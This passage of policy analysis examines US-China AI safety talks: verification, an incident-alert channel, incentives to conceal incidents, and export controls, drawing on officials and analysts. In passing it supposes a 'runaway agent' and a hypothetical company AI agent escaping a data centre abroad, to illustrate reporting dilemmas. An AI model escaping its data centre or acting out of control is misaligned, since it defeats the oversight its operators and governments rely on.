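So far, the United States and China have shown that they are willing to talk and make promises, but not that they would accept inspection. Agreement on talks and promises is poor evidence that they would. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, the same year they failed to agree on a handful of inspections for a test ban. In 1971 they promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons that might lead to war. American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile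 bases until after the INF Treaty of 1987.

China's position on nuclear weapons is similar. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared at Shenzhen that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Yet Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way arms negotiations neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If China thinks it is also behind in AI, it could use the same argument against AI inspections.

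### Why Washington will not go further

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work for the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, both are reluctant to cooperate because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Sisson and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also have modest hopes. Bresnick would start with a conversation about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system.

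Triolo thinks the incident channel could be useful when relations are tense but will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. That is hard to do, since a crisis is when each government would most want to know about the other's weaknesses. A brief alert in an agreed format would be easier to protect than an open-ended conversation between engineers.

Trump has argued against disclosure, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In September he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan. In November he said that the two countries could create safeguards together, but that whoever won the contest in AI would win overall.

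Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that Beijing would cheat on controls and use them to slow the United States. This is a serious objection to a limit on training runs, because the United States would lose its lead if it alone obeyed the limit. The objection is weaker against the dialogue and alert channel that the two governments have agreed to, because neither restricts what anyone may build.

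China could still cheat by not reporting incidents. If the United States reported every serious incident and China reported none, the United States would expose its failures and learn nothing in return. It could stop reporting too, but it might not know that China had concealed anything unless the incident had reached American networks. The channel therefore works best for incidents that cross the border, because the victim has some evidence of its own. If one country reports no accidents inside its closed laboratories, the other may not be able to tell whether none happened or some were concealed.

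Bessent supports the talks but is determined to keep the United States ahead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers are already using. On that view, the United States can safely warn China about a runaway agent but should not share anything that would help it catch up.

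### What Beijing wants from the talks

Chinese officials describe the talks as cooperation between two leading powers. In May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries needed to work together to develop and govern AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House in September, Xi said that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports. Foreign minister Wang Yi afterwards described a narrower aim for the dialogue, to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

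Xi's request would require far more disclosure than Wang's. Two countries can warn each other about criminals who misuse AI without revealing much about their own models. To draw on each other's strengths, they would have to share some of what makes those models good. Since American companies have the stronger models, Washington has reason to see the request as a polite way of asking for American technology. Beijing may also be asking the United States to sell it more chips.

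The scholars are more cautious than Xi. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants the two countries to cooperate in practical ways while they compete. The scholar in aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap. Her list is close to what McGuire and Bresnick consider possible, so specialists on the two sides seem to disagree less than their presidents do.

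Cui Fan, a professor of economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appears to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. This is a fair summary of Bessent's position, and it explains why Chinese officials keep returning to export controls. They raised the issue in Geneva in 2024 and again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department issued new rules restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres outside China.

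American export controls give Beijing its own reason to be careful with the incident channel. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped from a data centre in another Asian country, where the company was renting American chips. If Beijing honestly reported where the agent was running, the Commerce Department could discover a gap in its rules, and the company might lose access to the chips. Washington could promise not to use alerts in this way, but Beijing could not check how American officials had found the data centre.
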